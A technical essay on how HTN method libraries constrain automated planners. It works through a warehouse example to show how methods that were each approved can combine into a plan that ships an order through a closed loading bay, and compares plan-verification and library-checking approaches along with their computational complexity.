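SHOP2 could use this library without changing its procedure. It would take every action from a method, and each plan would come with a full decomposition tree, though the tree would show only "achieve" repeated. If someone had approved the five methods, every plan would follow approved methods. The assurance must therefore come from how narrow the methods are, which a reviewer has to judge for each library.

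A reviewer would probably notice a task that can become any action. Erol and colleagues mention another translation of STRIPS domains that would be easier to miss. For each effect of each action, they write a method that first achieves the action's preconditions and then performs the action. Applied to the bus, this gives roughly:

```
be in San Francisco  →  be in the bus, get out at San Francisco
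be in the bus        →  be at the bus stop, get into the bus
```

These methods resemble ordinary travel advice, but together they allow the traveller to ride without a ticket, because having a ticket is not a precondition of either action.

### How to recognise a loose library

A library is recursive if a task can appear among its own subtasks, directly or several levels down. A reviewer can find recursion fairly easily by drawing an arrow from each task to the subtasks in its methods and looking for a loop. If there is no loop and the set of objects is fixed, the library allows only finitely many plans, as Höller and colleagues showed, although there may be far too many to read.

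A library that contains a loop can still be strict. De Silva and colleagues give a recursive method for taking one block off another. If a third block is in the way, the planner first applies the same task to that one. The recursion ends at the top of the pile, and the plan contains only actions that pick up or put down blocks. The loop in "achieve", by contrast, lets the planner insert any action on each pass. A reviewer should therefore check what the planner can do on each pass and what makes it stop.

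Free parameters can make a library allow many more plans, even without recursion. If a method has two free parameters and each can be any of 50 objects, that one approved method has 2,500 versions. The kind of parameter matters too. Suppose a maintenance method includes the action "send command *c* to machine *m*" and no condition limits *c*. This one-step method allows everything the machine can do on command. A precondition that limits *c* to a short list of inspection commands would make the method much narrower.

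Tasks with generic names, such as "achieve", "prepare" or "resolve problem", and tasks named after a result need particular attention. Erol and colleagues point out that buying a house achieves the goal of having one but does not perform the task of building one. A reviewer who sees a task named "build a house" knows what kind of work to expect, but can't tell from "have a house" how the planner will get there. The methods for such a task may still be narrow, so the reviewer has to read all of them, including any added later.

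One generic task can undo the restrictions in an otherwise careful library. Suppose the bus method began with "prepare for the journey", and that task could be broken down into any action followed by the same task again. The traveller could then hitch-hike to any town and back before boarding, although the remaining steps would still require a ticket.

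## How approved methods can combine into a plan nobody approved

Even if every method is narrow, the planner may combine them into a plan that the reviewers would have rejected. A reviewer reads each method on its own, from its first step to its last. But when tasks are partially ordered, the planner may interleave their steps, as it did with the two deliveries, which can change the circumstances in which an approved step takes place.

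Goldman (2009), in *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, warns against treating methods like procedures in a computer program, because a planner selects and combines methods and may interleave their steps, whereas a computer executes a procedure as written. His example is a method for photographing a place on a map, which is guaranteed to get the photograph when there is one target. If there are two, the planner applies the method twice, and the vehicle may repeatedly turn back and forth between the targets. The resulting plans can be arbitrarily bad even though the library's only method for the job is correct.

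### Shipping an order during maintenance

Oates gives an example in which the interleaved procedures are different and the result breaks a rule. A robot has to ship an order and also carry out maintenance on its loading bay, and the two tasks are unordered. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. The shipping methods have the precondition that the bay is open. Oates labels the three shipping actions *a*, *b* and *c*, which could stand for loading the order, dispatching it and handing the driver the paperwork at the bay door:

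```
maintain the bay  →  k (close the bay), then r (reopen the bay)
ship              →  send the order and c (hand over paperwork), unordered
                     precondition: the bay is open
send the order    →  a (load), then b (dispatch)
                     precondition: the bay is open
```

None of the five actions has a precondition, so only the methods can rule out a plan. The actions can come in 120 orders. Loading comes before dispatching in half of these, and closing comes before reopening in half of those, which leaves 30.

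HDDL's rule allows all 30. Under this rule, a method's precondition must hold at some point before the method's first action, but other actions may come in between. The planner can check that the bay is open at the start, close it and then load the order.

SHOP2 checks the precondition directly before the method's first action. The first action of "send the order" is always *a*, and the first action of "ship" is *a* or *c*, whichever comes earlier. This excludes two groups of plans:

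- Loading takes place while the bay is closed. The plan must then contain *k*, *a*, *r*, *b* or *k*, *a*, *b*, *r* in that order, and *c* can go in any of five positions, which makes 10 plans.
- Loading takes place while the bay is open, but the paperwork comes first and falls in the closed period. The only such plan is *k*, *c*, *r*, *a*, *b*.

SHOP2 therefore allows 19 of the 30 plans. Oates's count ends there, since his subject is when a precondition has to hold. A warehouse manager would probably care more about how many plans keep every shipping action out of the closed period. In those plans nothing can come between *k* and *r*, because all the other actions are shipping actions. The shipping actions have three possible orders (*abc*, *acb* and *cab*), and the pair *kr* can go before them, after them or in either of the two gaps. Three times four is 12, so seven of SHOP2's 19 plans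 still have the robot shipping through a closed bay:

| Plan | What happens while the bay is closed |
|---|---|
| *c a k b r* | Dispatch |
| *a c k b r* | Dispatch |
| *a k b r c* | Dispatch |
| *a k c b r* | Paperwork, dispatch |
| *a k b c r* | Dispatch, paperwork |
| *a b k c r* | Paperwork |
| *a k c r b* | Paperwork |

In all seven plans, the robot loads the order before the bay closes, so the preconditions of both shipping methods hold when those methods start. The planner then switches to maintenance and doesn't have to check the bay again before it continues with shipping. A reviewer who read "precondition: the bay is open" as a condition on the whole procedure would have approved the library without expecting any of these plans.

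Even with SHOP2's check at the start, a method's precondition can stop holding before the method's first real action, because some methods have no subtasks. Suppose the shipping method began with fetching the order, and the method for fetching did nothing if the order was already at the bay. The planner could start shipping while the bay was open and complete the fetching without any action. Line 20 of the procedure would then allow it to do any available task, such as closing the bay, before loading the order. The finished plan would close the bay before any shipping step. Oates follows SHOP2 in treating an empty method as an action that does nothing, so the precondition has to hold only before that action, which doesn't appear in the plan.

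### One file with two meanings

Höller and colleagues knew about the weakness in HDDL's rule when they designed the language. They explain that planners usually implement a method precondition by adding an action that checks it before the method's other subtasks. With totally ordered tasks, nothing can change the state between the check and the first real action, so HDDL's rule and SHOP2's allow the same plans. If the tasks are only partially ordered, the condition may no longer hold by the time the method starts. Höller and colleagues included method preconditions anyway because people often used them. They also objected that people writing methods mostly use preconditions as search advice, which is contrary to the purpose of PDDL.

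Checking a precondition too early may do little harm if it is only advice, but the timing matters much more if it is meant to prevent an unsafe shipment. Given the same file, a planner that follows the HDDL standard and one that follows SHOP2's rule can accept different plans as solutions. In the shipping example, they differ on 11 of the 30 plans.

According to Oates, programs that check finished plans differ in the same way. Some require the precondition to hold directly before the first action, while others follow HDDL. An organisation that approves a library therefore needs to know which rule its planner uses and whether its checker uses the same one. Oates suggests letting authors declare the rule they intended in their HDDL files.

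### Oates's lock

HDDL's designers left out the stricter rule because they saw no easy way to translate it into ordinary HTN planning. Without a translation, every planner would have needed special support for the rule. Finding a translation for partially ordered tasks remained an open problem until Oates solved it in 2026.

A method's first action may be several levels down in the decomposition tree, and different plans may start with different subtasks. Oates's translation therefore replaces each method with several versions, each marking one subtask as the one that must supply the first action. If that subtask is compound, the method used for it must also mark a subtask, and so on down to an action.

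He then adds two facts, "free" and "lock", exactly one of which is true at any time:

| Step | Requires | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Check that begins a chain of marked subtasks | Its method's precondition and "free" | Replaces "free" with "lock" |
| Check for a method further down the same chain | Its method's precondition and "lock" | None |
| Marked action at the end of the chain | "lock" | Its usual effects, and replaces "lock" with "free" |
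| Any other action | "free" | Its usual effects |

After the first check, all unrelated actions must wait until the marked action is done. The lock does not need to record which chain is using it. A chain that has not begun cannot interfere, because its first check requires "free", and a completed chain has no checks or marked actions left.

In the shipping example, if the planner checks the precondition of "ship" before closing the bay, it has to wait for the first shipping action before it can close the bay, because closing requires "free". If it closes the bay first, the check fails until the bay reopens. Oates listed every plan the translated problem allows and found exactly the 19 that satisfy SHOP2's rule. The translated problem can grow with the square of the original's size, but it grows at most linearly if every method is totally ordered.

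Oates used Anthropic's Claude to help develop the proofs, and he verified the main theorem with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The theorem is that the translated problem allows the same plans as the original does under the stricter rule. He does not list his proof that SHOP2 follows the stricter rule among the results checked in Lean.

The lock opens again as soon as the first action is done, and the rest of the procedure can still interleave with other tasks. The lock therefore lets any standard HTN planner apply the stricter rule, but it does not rule out the seven plans that ship through a closed bay.

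### What the author of a library can do

The simplest remedy is to fix the order of the tasks. If all shipping must finish before maintenance begins, only three plans remain, one for each order of the shipping actions. All three are safe, but the fixed order also rules out nine other safe plans, including those that do the maintenance between loading and dispatch.

Ordering the steps within each method does not stop the planner from interleaving steps from different tasks. In Höller and colleagues' example, every method is totally ordered, but the problem file lists two deliveries without an order between them, so the planner may interleave their steps. Whoever writes the problem can therefore allow interleaving that a reviewer would not see in the method library.

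SHOP2 also has a keyword, ":immediate", which tells the planner to do a subtask directly after the previous one. If whoever writes the maintenance method marks reopening the bay as immediate, *k* and *r* are always adjacent and exactly the 12 safe plans remain. Real maintenance would have further steps between closing and reopening, and each would need the keyword. The robot could then do nothing else until the bay was open again, not even a harmless task elsewhere in the warehouse.

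The aircraft library that Nau and colleagues print applies the keyword to only some steps. After a passenger boards, the planner records the aircraft's next destination, and the flight and the passenger's exit must follow immediately. The recording step does not have the keyword, so the planner can board other passengers after the first one and before the aircraft leaves.

Ilghami warns that only one immediate task may be ready at a time. If two unordered procedures both begin with an immediate task, the Java version's behaviour is undefined. Each method might be correct by itself, so a reviewer would have to consider them together to notice the conflict. HDDL has no keyword for immediate tasks. Its first version supports only ordering, simple constraints on variables and method preconditions.

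A reservation flag is an ordinary fact that shows whether something is in use, like a truck's availability in the delivery example. If shipping and maintenance both reserve the bay before their first step and free it after their last, they cannot interleave with each other, though either can interleave with work elsewhere. Not counting the reservation steps, six plans remain, with maintenance either before or after all the shipping.

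A method's precondition may not be enough to enforce a flag. The delivery library's check for an available truck works under SHOP2's rule, but under HDDL's rule the planner could check truck t1 for both deliveries before reserving it for either, and then reserve it twice. When the first delivery freed t1, the truck would count as available even though the second delivery still needed it. The library's author can prevent this by making availability a precondition of the reserving action itself. A flag also has no effect on methods that don't use it, so anyone who later adds another method for closing the bay must include a step that reserves the bay.

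SHOP2 can also *protect* a fact, which bars the planner from using any action that would make the fact false until another action ends the protection. In Ilghami's example, driving a truck to a package protects the truck's location and loading the package ends the protection, so no other task can send the truck away in between. If several tasks protect the same fact, the planner keeps a count of the protections, and the fact stays protected until all of them have ended.

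Goldman recommends this for the photography method. When he protected the vehicle's position during its approach to one target, the planner could no longer insert a trip towards the other. The vehicle could still transmit data on the way, which a rule of finishing one target at a time would have prevented. The protection has to begin in the same step as the action whose result it protects. Otherwise, if one task sets a drone's sensor and then protects the setting, another task could change it in between.

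Nau and colleagues did not use protections at the 2002 competition, because they found flags and the immediate keyword more convenient.

The author can also put the condition on the actions. If loading, dispatching and handing over paperwork each require an open bay, the 12 safe plans remain under both HDDL's rule and SHOP2's. The condition applies whichever method uses the action, including methods added later. This is probably the best place for a fixed physical or legal requirement. It is less suitable for a requirement that belongs to one procedure. For example, the robot may be allowed to load test crates behind a closed door during maintenance, but not customers' orders. The author would then need separate actions for the two kinds of loading, or an extra fact to distinguish them.

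*HDDL 2.1* proposes a way to state such requirements in the method. A method's author could require a condition to hold at the start of a procedure, at its end or throughout. Requiring the bay to be open throughout shipping would leave the same six plans as the reservation flag.

| Safeguard | Plans allowed | Plans with shipping through a closed bay |
|---|---|---|
| Method preconditions under HDDL's rule | 30 | 18 |
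| Method preconditions under SHOP2's rule | 19 | 7 |
| Reopening the bay marked as immediate | 12 | 0 |
| Open bay required by each shipping action | 12 | 0 |
| Bay reserved for the whole of each procedure | 6 | 0 |
| All shipping before maintenance | 3 | 0 |

### Methods that fail together without interleaving

Methods can combine harmfully even when the order of every step is fixed. The planner may use any applicable method for each compound subtask, so a plan can combine two methods whose authors made different assumptions about what the other steps would do.

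*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) reports this problem from earlier research on programs that learn methods from example plans, citing *HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008). When the planner used methods learned from a single example, its plans were always correct. As the researchers added methods learned from other examples, the methods interacted in unexpected ways, and some plans no longer accomplished their tasks. *ChatHTN* doesn't say how often this happened or describe a particular case.

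Suppose in one example a truck brings a package to the airport and leaves it in the truck, and the flight method begins by moving the package from the truck to the aircraft. In another example, the package is already on the aircraft when the flight task begins, so the flight method only has the aircraft take off. The truck and flight methods within each example work together. But if the planner combines the first example's truck method with the second example's flight method, the aircraft leaves while the package is still in the truck. This happens even though every action is possible and no steps are interleaved.

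Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to see the same effect in ChatHTN, a planner that uses ChatGPT to break down a task when it has no suitable method. Their hand-written methods gave correct plans when used alone, but sometimes gave wrong ones when combined with ChatGPT's suggestions. They therefore wrote down the intended result of every compound task and had the planner check for it after the task's last step, including when a hand-written method was used. If the result is missing, the planner goes back and tries something else.

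In the airport example, this check would detect that the package had not arrived. But if the intended result in Oates's example was only that the order had been shipped, the check would miss the closed bay, because all 30 plans ship the order.

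## Checking each plan compared with checking the library

Once someone has written down the rule against shipping through a closed bay, a program can easily check a finished plan against it. The program reads the plan's actions in order and rejects the plan if a shipping action occurs while the bay is closed. This check doesn't use the methods, so anyone who already runs it might wonder what an approved library adds.

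An *execution check* shows that each action in a finished plan is possible when its turn comes, and that the plan reaches the goal and follows any stated rules. A *derivation check* shows that the methods could have produced the plan. A *library check* needs no plan and shows that nothing the methods can produce would break a stated rule.

### Executing the plan on paper

An execution check starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. Lin, Olz and colleagues note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that this takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. VAL, the best-known program for this check, dates from 2004.

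Checking the twelve-action delivery plan takes twelve steps. If the user has stated that p1 should end up at l3 and p2 at l4, the plan fails the check because both packages are still in the trucks when the trucks get home. The methods contain no unloading step, and the execution check reveals this without anyone having to read the methods.

### Deriving a plan from the methods

A derivation check is harder because a finished plan is only a list of actions, and the checker has to work out which procedure each action came from. Suppose a task list contains many unordered procedures, each a fixed sequence of any length that uses only two kinds of action, *up* and *down*. One might be up, up, down and another down, up, down, down. The checker must assign every action in a long plan to one of these procedures. If it assigns an early *up* to the wrong one, it may not detect the mistake until much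 later, when the remaining actions do not fit.

*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) proves that this small problem is NP-complete, even though its actions have no preconditions or effects. A program can quickly confirm a correct answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm quickly finds the answer in every case. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) had proved that derivation checks in general are NP-complete. The general problem is no harder than that because any plan the methods can produce has a fairly short derivation. Not counting steps that only delete a task, the derivation needs at most (number of actions) × (number of compound tasks + 1) steps.

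If the initial task list and every method are totally ordered, checking a plan takes polynomial time. Tasks can't interrupt each other, so each task's actions form one unbroken stretch of the plan. The checker can record in a table which tasks could have produced each stretch, starting with the shortest. A plan with 12 actions has 78 stretches, and one with 100 actions has 5,050. If tasks can interleave, a task's actions may be any group of actions in the plan. There are 4,095 such groups for 12 actions, and for 100 actions the number of groups has 31 digits. Behnke and colleagues prove the polynomial result by turning the methods into a context-free grammar, for which fast parsing algorithms have existed for decades.

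These results assume that all variables have already been replaced with particular objects. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) show in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that the check can be much harder if the methods still contain variables, even when every method is totally ordered. A method may replace a task with the same task but different arguments, without adding any action. A long chain of such replacements can carry out a computation, using the arguments as memory, so even a very short plan may have an enormously long derivation.

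In the worst case the check needs exponential time, but if no method is empty it needs only polynomial memory. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones had no empty methods. The proof relies on tasks with a great many arguments, and no compound task in the delivery library has more than two, so the worst case may seldom arise in ordinary libraries.

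### The decomposition tree as evidence

A planner that builds its plan from methods can output the decomposition tree along with the plan, so the checker doesn't have to search for one. For each compound task in the tree, the checker looks up the method in the approved library and confirms that the subtasks match it, with the same objects in the same places. It also confirms that the method's precondition held at the required time and that the plan respects the order of the subtasks. This work grows with the size of the tree. The verifier in *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, by Lin, Behnke and Bercher, uses essentially the same conditions for a valid tree.

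The tree must also show each action's position in the plan. Behnke and colleagues warn that verification remains NP-complete even with information about the decomposition, and the ups and downs problem shows how this can happen. It has no compound tasks to decompose, so the whole difficulty lies in matching the actions to the procedures. Numbering the actions in the tree removes that difficulty.

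Nau and colleagues' printed tree for their two deliveries would fail this test, because the task of returning truck t1 specifies l1 but the move below it starts from l3. An execution check would still accept the plan. This drawing error is harmless, but the same comparison would reveal where a planner had departed from an approved method.

A plan can have a valid tree and still be unsafe. All seven SHOP2 plans that route shipments through the closed bay have valid trees, because the planner followed the methods correctly.

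For a plan straight from SHOP2, a derivation check mainly guards against bugs in the planner. It is more useful when the plan changes afterwards. *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)*, by Behnke, Höller and Biundo, includes the examples of a user who asks for a different step and a program that repairs a plan after a failure. A repaired plan may reach the goal but leave out a step that the procedure requires.

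A derivation check can also enforce a library without planning from it. Any planner could search freely and submit its plans to the checker, which would pass exactly those the library allows. TOAD, a planner from 2021, works somewhat like this. It searches a larger set of plans than the methods allow, then verifies the ones it finds. If assurance is the only aim, it doesn't matter whether the methods guide the search or filter its results, provided that both use the same rule for method preconditions. Using the methods during the search avoids wasted work and produces the derivation tree without a separate step.

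### How well verifiers work without a tree

Behnke and colleagues built the first verifier for HTN plans in 2017. Their program writes a logical formula that can be true only if some decomposition tree of limited height produces the plan. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. Keeping the formula small was difficult. With their earlier estimate of how tall a tree might have to be, many formulas would have had well over a billion clauses. They found estimates up to 1,000 times lower, and the largest formula then had 390 million clauses. Most checks took less than 100 seconds, and the slowest took 1,123 seconds.

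In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared a faster verifier with an approach that turns verification into a new planning problem, which has a solution only if the plan is valid. They tested both on 1,211 valid and 339 invalid plans from the partially ordered track of the 2020 competition. To make the test harder, they had created many of the invalid plans by making one change to a valid plan, either adding, deleting or swapping actions. Each verifier had ten minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per plan.

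| Verifier | Valid plans confirmed (of 1,211) | Invalid plans rejected (of 339) |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, close estimate of tree height | 1,206 | 339 |
| Lin and colleagues, rough estimate of tree height | 1,206 | 317 |
| New planning problem, SAT-based planner | 1,201 | 64 |
| New planning problem, forward-search planner | 1,115 | 300 |

A verifier can confirm a valid plan by finding one tree, but to reject an invalid plan it has to rule out every tree, so the estimate of the height matters more for rejection. The SAT-based planner rejected 64 plans, all of them trivial cases in which the plan contained an action that did not exist in the problem.

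To create invalid plans, Lin and colleagues altered 300 valid ones and discarded those that were still valid. This added only 201 plans to the invalid set, so about a third of the altered plans were apparently still solutions. In these domains, a plan can evidently contain a mistake and still pass a derivation check.

Their verifier follows HDDL's rule for method preconditions, so it would accept all 30 plans in the shipping example, including the 11 that SHOP2 cannot produce.

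### Checking every plan a library allows

Execution and derivation checks deal with one plan at a time. To check a whole library against a rule, one can turn the rule into a planning problem and ask a planner to break it. The warehouse rule is that no shipping action may take place while the bay is closed. The reviewer adds a new fact, "violation", which is false at the start, and replaces each shipping action with two versions:

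```
load  →  load while open      requires an open bay
load  →  load while closed    requires a closed bay; makes "violation" true
```

Here "load" is now a compound task with two methods, and the conditions belong to the two new actions. The same change applies to dispatching and handing over paperwork. Otherwise the new actions have the same preconditions and effects as the old ones, and no action makes "violation" false. The reviewer requires "violation" to be true at the end of the plan.

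Suppose the altered problem has a solution. If the reviewer changes the new action names back to the old ones, the result is a plan that the original library allows. Since "violation" is true at the end, some shipping action took place while the bay was closed, so the plan breaks the rule. Now suppose instead that the original library allows a plan that breaks the rule. At the point where it does so, the altered problem uses the "closed" version of the action, "violation" becomes true and stays true, and the plan is a solution. The library is therefore safe, from that start state and for that task list, exactly when the altered problem has no solution:

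*solutions of the altered problem = plans the library allows ∩ plans that break the rule*

Under SHOP2's rule for preconditions, the altered shipping problem has the same seven solutions as before. The planner might return *a b k c r*, in which the robot hands over the paperwork while the bay is closed. This solution comes with a decomposition tree that shows the reviewer which methods combined to produce it. If the reviewer then marks reopening the bay as immediate and runs the check again, there is no solution.

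The same approach works for any rule that a checker can follow with a fixed number of facts. For example, enforcing a rule that nobody may dispatch an order before inspecting it would require the inspection to add a fact recording that it took place. Lauer and colleagues do something similar in one of their proofs, where they add facts that record which action took place at each step and then require a particular record at the end.

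The result holds only for one start state and one task list. A library that is safe with one order may be unsafe with two. The reviewer can cover many start states by adding a set-up task that runs first and whose methods make each uncertain fact true or false. The planner then searches for a violation from any of those states. The reviewer still has to fix the set of objects in advance, so a check with three trucks does not cover a fourth.

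### What a library check costs

Deciding whether the altered problem has a solution is ordinary HTN planning, so the known limits of HTN planning apply. There is no easier method in general, because adding a final action that breaks a rule turns any HTN problem into a question about safety. The library is then safe exactly when the original problem has no solution, so a program that could always answer the safety question could also decide whether any HTN problem has a solution.

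For some libraries, no such program can exist. Erol and colleagues prove this with two unordered tasks whose methods encode two grammars. One fact tracks which task goes next, forcing the tasks to alternate, and the second task must repeat each symbol the first produces. A plan exists only if the two grammars have a sentence in common, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars. Every method in the proof is totally ordered and has at most two subtasks, and only the top-level tasks interleave. They also show that the problem can be undecidable for a single fixed library, when only the start state and the task list vary.

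In these cases, if the planner tries longer and longer derivations, it will eventually reach a plan that breaks the rule, if there is one. But if the library is safe, the search may never end, and the reviewer may never learn that it is safe.

Restrictions on the methods make the question decidable. Erol and colleagues showed that it is enough to rule out recursion or to require a total order throughout. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, then worked out the exact cost for each combination:

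| Recursion in the methods | Order of tasks | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| None | Partial | NEXPTIME | 2-NEXPTIME |
| Only through a method's last subtask | Total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Only through a method's last subtask | Partial | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPSPACE |
| Any | Total | EXPTIME | 2-EXPTIME |
| Any | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable |

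PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory relative to the size of the problem description, though they may take exponential time. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE stand for exponential time and exponential memory. NEXPTIME means that a program could confirm a supplied rule-breaking derivation in exponential time. The prefix "2-" means that the exponent grows exponentially. Erol and colleagues had shown that exponential time is always enough for totally ordered problems without variables, and Alford and colleagues proved that the hardest cases need it.

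Checking takes a lot of computation even without recursion, because a small library can produce very long plans. One of Alford and colleagues' proofs uses a chain of tasks in which each task breaks down into two copies of the next. With 30 such methods, the plan has more than a billion actions.

If the methods refer to objects only through variables, the complexity for partially ordered libraries without recursion falls from 2-NEXPTIME to NEXPTIME. The delivery library does not meet this condition as written, because its methods name the trucks' home.

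All these bounds assume a finite set of facts, so they do not cover a library that does unrestricted arithmetic or calls outside programs, as SHOP2's libraries may.

The bounds also describe the worst case, and the shipping problem has only 120 possible orders to try. The verifier tests may be a better guide to what planners can do in practice. A library check succeeds only if a planner can prove that a problem has no solution, and rejecting an invalid plan by turning the check into a new planning problem requires the same kind of proof. The forward-search planner proved this for 300 of 339 invalid plans, while the SAT-based planner failed on every nontrivial case. A library check will probably be harder for planners, because it has to cover plans of every length the methods allow instead of a single plan of known length.

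### Model checking for agents with plan libraries

Engineers already check whole libraries for a related kind of software, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A BDI agent has a set of beliefs about the world and a library of plan rules, each of which gives a goal, a condition and a recipe. These parts correspond closely to those of HTN planning. As de Silva summarizes in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, a plan rule corresponds to a method, an agent's goal to a compound task, and its beliefs to the state.

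Model checking examines every state a system can reach and reports any path that breaks a stated rule. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed it for BDI agents and applied it to the decision-making of autonomous systems such as satellites. They check what the agent chooses to do given its beliefs, so a choice that passed the check can still turn out badly if a sensor gives the agent false information.

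A result about an agent's library does not automatically apply to a planner's, or vice versa. As de Silva explains, an HTN planner works out a complete plan before execution begins, whereas a BDI agent chooses recipes while it acts and tries another when one fails. Suppose the robot can load and dispatch an order through a closed bay, but then needs a signature from a driver who isn't there. SHOP2 would discard this attempt during planning because it cannot be completed, but a BDI agent might already have dispatched the order.

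The derivation with the "violation" fact considers only complete plans, so it would miss this. If an agent acts before it has a complete plan, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent can reach a bad state at any point, even if the remaining tasks can never be finished. Brand and colleagues study this question, which they call *state reachability*. It is NP-complete even with no compound tasks, at most five kinds of action and at most four reachable states. They also find easier cases, for example when the number of states is fixed, there are no compound tasks and all the tasks are unordered.

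De Silva proposes letting the agent plan ahead. He translates HTN methods into plan rules and has the agent look for a complete decomposition before it acts, which guarantees that it follows the guidelines in the original methods.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

If every plan must pass an execution check before anyone acts on it, the accepted plans will follow the checker's rules whether or not the library is safe. Checking the library can also establish that the planner will never produce a plan that breaks those rules. This is useful if a rejection would come at a bad moment, or if some plans reach the robot unchecked, but it doesn't make the accepted plans any safer. To add protection beyond the execution check, the library therefore has to exclude harmful plans that the rules don't cover.

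A method library can exclude plans that its author never imagined. If the traveller from Phoenix rides the bus without a ticket, the plan passes an execution check unless someone has written a rule about tickets. The bus method excludes this plan because the method includes buying a ticket. It also excludes anything else the traveller might do on the way, including actions added to the model later. The expert who wrote the method didn't have to anticipate these plans, or even know why the usual procedure has the steps it has.

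Some evidence suggests that procedures can be easier to write down than the facts behind them. Nau and colleagues prepared a transport domain called UM-Translog-2 for the 2002 competition. They found it relatively straightforward to write as an HTN domain, but took several months to work out how to express it in PDDL for the other competitors. This is only one domain, from a team that specialised in HTN planning, and a checker's rules need not describe everything a PDDL domain does. Still, if the specialists needed months, an organisation that replaced its procedures with a list of rules would probably leave something out.

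But experts can also write much of what they know as prohibitions. TLPlan and TALplanner rely on such rules, written in temporal logic, a notation for describing how facts change over time. A single rule could require the bay to stay open from the start of shipping to the end. No method in the shipping library contains this requirement because it concerns how two procedures fit together, and such requirements are more natural to write as rules.

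Prohibitions also worked about as well as methods in the 2002 competition. SHOP2, which uses methods, solved 899 of 904 problems, and TLPlan, which uses prohibitions, solved 894. TALplanner, which also uses prohibitions, solved 610 but did not attempt the numeric domains. None of the three consistently found better plans than the others. These results show that experts could put enough of their knowledge into prohibitions to guide a planner through hundreds of problems. But the competition compared speed and plan quality on well-defined problems, so it does not show how well either kind of knowledge keeps out harmful plans.

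The two approaches differ most in what happens when an expert forgets something. The planner may return a harmful plan if the expert forgets a prohibition, whereas a forgotten method makes it lose a useful plan and perhaps find none at all. Methods are therefore the better choice for someone worried mainly about harm. But an expert can also forget a step or a condition *within* a method, and then every plan that uses the method has the same fault. The printed delivery library has a fault of this kind, so no plan made with it can deliver a package, however many trucks are available.

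Nau and colleagues report that Bacchus and Kabanza, the developers of TLPlan, argued that each kind of knowledge is useful in different situations and that combining them deserves study. For assurance, combining them is fairly simple. The planner builds plans from approved methods, and a separate program checks each plan against the goal and the rules.

### When two checks share a flaw

Using both an execution check and a derivation check helps when one detects what the other misses, but not when both rely on the same mistaken description of the world.

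| Fault | Execution check | Derivation check |
|---|---|---|
| The transport method has no unloading step, and the user has stated where the package should go | Catches it | Misses it |
| The planner interrupts shipping to close the bay, and a rule forbids this | Catches it | Misses it |
| The plan leaves out the bus ticket, and no rule mentions tickets | Misses it | Catches it |
| Someone deletes a required inspection from the finished plan, and no rule or later action depends on it | Misses it | Catches it |
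| The action for closing the bay does not record that the bay is closed | Misses it | Misses it |
| The start state lists a truck as available, but it has broken down | Misses it | Misses it |

A library check would also miss the last two faults, because it uses the same actions and start state. A planner could prove that the altered problem has no solution, and the robot would still ship through a closed bay.

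Shared mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose each check misses 10 out of every 100 harmful plans. If the misses are independent, about one harmful plan in 100 gets past both checks. But if eight of the ten misses come from a wrong action description that both checks use, at least eight do.

SHOP's disqualification from two domains in 2000 shows how a second description can expose a fault. A derivation check against the team's hand-written descriptions would have found nothing wrong with SHOP's plans, but the plans were incorrect according to the competition's own PDDL descriptions. The faults appeared in only some of the problems in those domains, so a few successful trial runs might not have revealed them.

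The team's later translator from PDDL dealt with the cause by giving SHOP2 the same actions the judges used. A wrong method could no longer make SHOP2 treat an impossible action as possible, as long as nobody changed the translated preconditions and effects.

This was a good solution for a competition, where the PDDL file is correct by definition, but a warehouse's file can be wrong. If an engineer generates the actions for both the planner and the checker from one file, the two will always agree, and the check won't catch a mistake in that file. If two people had described the loading bay separately, one of them might have remembered to include the effect that the bay is closed after the closing action, and the disagreement would have shown up as a rejected plan. However, somebody then has to investigate every disagreement, including those in which the planner was right and the checker was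 wrong.

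## What the restriction costs in capability

If people forget to write a method, the planner may find no plan, or only a worse one than the available actions would allow. They can prevent both problems by writing more methods, but that takes work.

### Two packages and a closed road

Suppose we add the missing unloading step to the delivery library. Truck t1 is at home, and two packages at l1 have to go to l3. Each transport task sends a truck from home to l1, on to l3 and back home, so the plan has 14 actions, six of them drives. A human driver with room for both packages would make one trip, with nine actions, three of them drives. The methods rule out this plan, even though the actions allow it. Interleaving the two tasks doesn't remove any drives, because each task includes its own three.

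Suppose the road from l1 to l3 is closed, but the truck can still reach l3 through l5. A classical planner would add the extra drive. The HTN planner finds no plan, because its transport method calls for a single move from l1 to l3.

Both gaps are easy to fill, with one method for carrying two packages together and another for driving through an intermediate place. But the new methods may be narrow too. The two-package method cannot handle a third package, and the detour method fails if there are two intermediate stops. The planner in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* had this problem with a method it had learned for search and rescue, which did not work when there were more survivors. A recursive method could handle any number of packages or stops, but it takes more care to write and review.

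### The restriction and the gaps

These losses come from gaps in the library. A complete library, as Kambhampati and colleagues define it, covers every desirable plan, so it can exclude only plans its author doesn't want. The loss due to the restriction itself is whatever those excluded plans would have saved.

Suppose it is 10 km from home to l1, 20 km from l1 to l3 and 10 km from l3 back home. A 12 km shortcut also runs from l1 to l3 through a pedestrian area, but the company doesn't want its trucks to use it. Taking the shortcut is one of the actions, but no method includes it.

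| Best plan for both packages | Distance | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate trips | 80 km | A planner with the present library |
| One shared trip | 40 km | A planner with a complete library |
| One shared trip through the pedestrian area | 32 km | A classical planner |

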